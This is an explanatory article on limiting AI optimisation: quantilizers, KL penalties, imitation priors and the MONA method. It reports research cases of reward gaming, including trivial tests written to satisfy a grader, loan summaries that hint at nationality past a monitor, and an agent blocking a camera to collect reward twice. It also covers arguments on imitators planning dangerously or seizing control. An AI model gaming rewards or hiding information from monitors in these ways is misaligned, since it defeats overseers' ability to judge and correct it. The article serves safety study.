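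The proof doesn't depend on the utility estimates, so the bound holds however wrong they are. With $q = 0.01$, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted policy. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000. The bound guarantees nothing if the person would cause one in every 50 decisions, because 100 times that rate is more than one disaster per decision.

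Taylor also proves that no strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. The guarantee limits each action's probability to $1/q$ times its trusted probability, so the best strategy gives the highest-ranked actions that full amount.

An ordinary planner that picks the best of $N$ independent proposals has a similar guarantee. It can only choose an action that appears in its sample, and the chance that a given action appears is at most $N$ times its probability under the proposal model. With 100 candidates, the planner's expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of a single proposal. The small samples that made it hard to find three invests also limit the harm from a bad score. A planner that repeatedly shifts its proposals towards high scores, as MPPI does, loses this guarantee.

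*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested a quantilizing agent in a grid of tiles. Good tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile appeared to give 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary reinforcement learner got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent observed about as much reward but earned far more true reward. Its results varied more between runs, and the best threshold depended on the number of good tiles, which a designer might not know.

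The guarantee weakens when a system makes many decisions. If harm comes only from a particular pair of actions, quantilizing each decision separately can make that pair $1/q^2$ times as likely, or 10,000 times for $q = 0.01$. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at $1/q$, or 100, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects, because the quantilizer may multiply the harms without keeping the benefits that balanced them.

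### KL penalties

Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty to keep a model close to its imitation prior during reinforcement learning. They freeze a copy of the imitation-trained model and subtract from the reward $\lambda$ times the new model's KL divergence from that copy. The ceiling formula for robot planners comes from the same penalised score, so the best policy is again the prior reweighted by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the frozen copy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

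An output with zero probability under the copy stays at zero. But the penalty is an average, so it doesn't limit how many times more likely a single rare plan can become. The table applies each method to whole plans in the quick/invest example, starting from the clone that invests 5% of the time. The last column assumes that the final 10 is an error and never arrives.

| Method | Chance of three invests | Return if the 10 is real | Return if it is an error |
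|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 0.0125% | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 1.25% | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 13% | 3.87 | 2.56 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99% | 9.96 | 0.02 |
| Best of 10,000 samples | 71% | 8.0 | 0.9 |

At $\lambda = 1$, investing three times is about 1,000 times as likely as under the clone, even though the KL divergence from the clone is only 0.82. Halving $\lambda$ makes it nearly certain. A suitable $\lambda$ therefore depends on how large the errors in the reward might be, whereas the quantilizer's factor of 100 stays the same whatever their size.

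Khattar and colleagues tested a form of KL-penalised choice on their robot. The planner sampled a candidate with exponential weights like those in MPPI, instead of always taking the top one. The table compares the two rules with 75 candidates, using one of the better settings for each type of error.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Top candidate: safe completion / violations | Softer choice: safe completion / violations |
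|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% |

Softer choice helped with all three errors, but no single setting was best for all of them, and very soft choice lost most of the benefit of searching. These results are somewhat better than a designer could expect, because the settings were chosen on the same tasks used to measure success.

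### Trusted people and a model of them

These guarantees are relative to the starting distribution, which in practice is a learned model of trusted people rather than the people themselves. Suppose a person would never take some disastrous action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could then take it 1% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that the same gap can defeat a KL penalty. Suppose a person never presses a button, and a predictor trained on that person gives a 0.5% probability of pressing it. This is a good prediction, with a KL divergence of only 0.005 from the person to the predictor. An agent that copies the predictor exactly incurs no penalty, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

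The paper's main theorem concerns situations that the training data doesn't cover. It assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of the data and more weight to simpler ones. One such explanation is that the person behaves normally until some new event and then tries to maximise reward. The data can't rule this out because the event has never happened.

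If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the predictor gives about $2^{-20}$ of its weight, or one part in a million, to explanations of this kind. An agent can then follow the reward-seeking policy after the event with a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most $20 \ln 2$, or about 14 nats, however long it acts. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

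Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 per conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

With a budget of 20, the agent used much of it early in the conversation to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and many silent exchanges fitted into one conversation. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent managed this only part of the time. Another language model judged the original Mixtral teacher better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-budget agent and 88.7% with the 20-budget agent.

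In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely while the average divergence per token stays low. The experiment shows that an agent can amplify a simple behaviour that its prior rarely produces, but it doesn't confirm the whole theorem, since silence is harmless and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor.

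One proposal is a more cautious prior, built from a set of plausible models of the person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and the remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The prior gives them 0.6 and 0.3, and asks for help 10% of the time. As long as the set includes a correct model of the person, no action gets more probability than the person would give it. A limit on the planner's KL divergence from this prior then also holds for its KL divergence from the person's behaviour.

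Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this prior for a large model. A planner using it could also ask for help often at first, although Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that it would need help less and less over time.

### One-step training with long-term approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that KL distance has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They limit the training horizon instead. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and it works as follows:

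1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, scores the immediate result and judges how useful the step will be later, without seeing what actually happens later.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to this score alone.
4. The agent takes the next step and gets a separate score, which does not affect training on the first step.

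Where ordinary reinforcement learning would add future rewards, MONA adds the overseer's approval $r^A$:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

In the quick/invest example, an overseer who understands investing would give an approval of 10 to invest as a first action and 2 to quick, matching the best returns still available after each. Invest then scores 10 and quick scores 3, so one-step training finds the best plan. An overseer who knows that the 10 is an accounting error would not give invest that approval. An overseer who doesn't see the point of investing would also withhold it, and the agent would miss the plan even if the 10 is real.

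Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval leads to an optimal policy. If approval reflects what an expert would earn after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert but may not do much better. With the clone's values as approval, the agent always takes quick and earns 3 instead of 2.85.

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model had a lower measured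 reward but wrote better code.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its wording, such as by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, yet it almost never triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's accuracy did not change. The MONA model's score also stayed near the best possible without knowing nationality.

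The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still used hints. They think the model already tended to avoid naming nationality before this training.

The third environment was a grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without gaming the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between MONA and ordinary training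 and began testing approval from a learned model.

The approval must not depend on outcomes, because basing it on real outcomes would bring back ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, and the hints about nationality came back. The agent had learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy.

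MONA also can't prevent gaming within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. Its agents can still learn to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

A drawback of MONA is that its agents rarely learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. For example, Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, a move that experts first took for a mistake. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which people could still monitor and correct, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

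### Imitation without a reward

Someone who distrusts every available reward could drop the reward and only imitate. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano grants that the safety argument for an agent that only does what its user would do is simple and strong. Such an agent would not plot to take over the world unless the user would. But a machine often can't do exactly what a person does.

Christiano gives the example of a person who stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise drops them. A robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in 10 seconds, but it can drop them just as the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly but drops the blocks 5% of the time, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. The KL divergence from robot to person gives the same ranking, since it is infinite for slow stacking and about 3 for constant failure. A strict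 KL limit would therefore forbid slow stacking, which is what the user wants.

One response is to have a person rate how well the robot's action serves the intended purpose, and have the robot maximise that rating. Christiano considers this sensible but notes that it brings back maximisation and its risks.

David Krueger raises a different worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well should learn something like a planning process, though not exactly the right one. If the person plans over a limited horizon and the model learns to plan without a limit, it might pursue goals in dangerous ways that the person never would. Krueger is unsure how serious this is, and adds that small errors may be harmless and that designers could choose models that are unlikely to plan.

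Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the data would correct such an error. Human planning is limited and a little lazy, so it is easy to distinguish from planning that seizes every available resource. No person has ever taken control of humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly.

Cohen and Hutter also answer the suggestion that a hidden planner might imitate people during training and pursue its own goals later. They argue that training would tend to replace such a planner with something simpler or more useful, because the planner would only be passing on the output of the part that does the imitating.

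Their reply is strongest for situations like those in the data, where a limited planner and an unlimited one would visibly behave differently, and weaker for new situations, where the model has to extrapolate. Even there, a good imitator would probably give extreme behaviour a low probability, so a system that only samples from it would rarely act that way. But reinforcement learning or a wide search can make the same behaviour common, as in the silent-teacher experiment. Michael Cohen's two positions are therefore compatible, because one is about imitation alone and the other is about an optimiser that starts from an imitator.

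A model can game a task's reward even without reinforcement learning on that task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models, with no training on the tasks, earned high visible rewards while neglecting hidden safety goals. This is weak evidence against pure imitation, because leading models have usually had reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Lost returns and avoided harm

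The case for optimising over long horizons is strongest when the reward matches the goal exactly. In Go, a win counts however strange the moves, so keeping a program close to human play only makes it weaker. Restrictions can also cause harm when they exclude an unfamiliar plan that would have prevented an accident or led to a better medicine.

The reason to restrict a planner is that it may make errors people can't find or undo. Developers usually fix reward gaming after they notice it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this works only if someone can recognise the bad behaviour, design a fix and replace the system before it does serious damage. If a long plan changes the evidence that people use to judge it, as blocking the camera did, a high score is weak evidence that the plan was good.

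The balance depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it does. If pursuing a false 10 does no damage beyond the lost rewards, the planner with 10,000 samples from the table above has a higher expected return than the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ whenever the 10 is at least 30% likely to be real. If pursuing a false 10 also does 100 points of damage, the 10 must be about 94% likely to be real.
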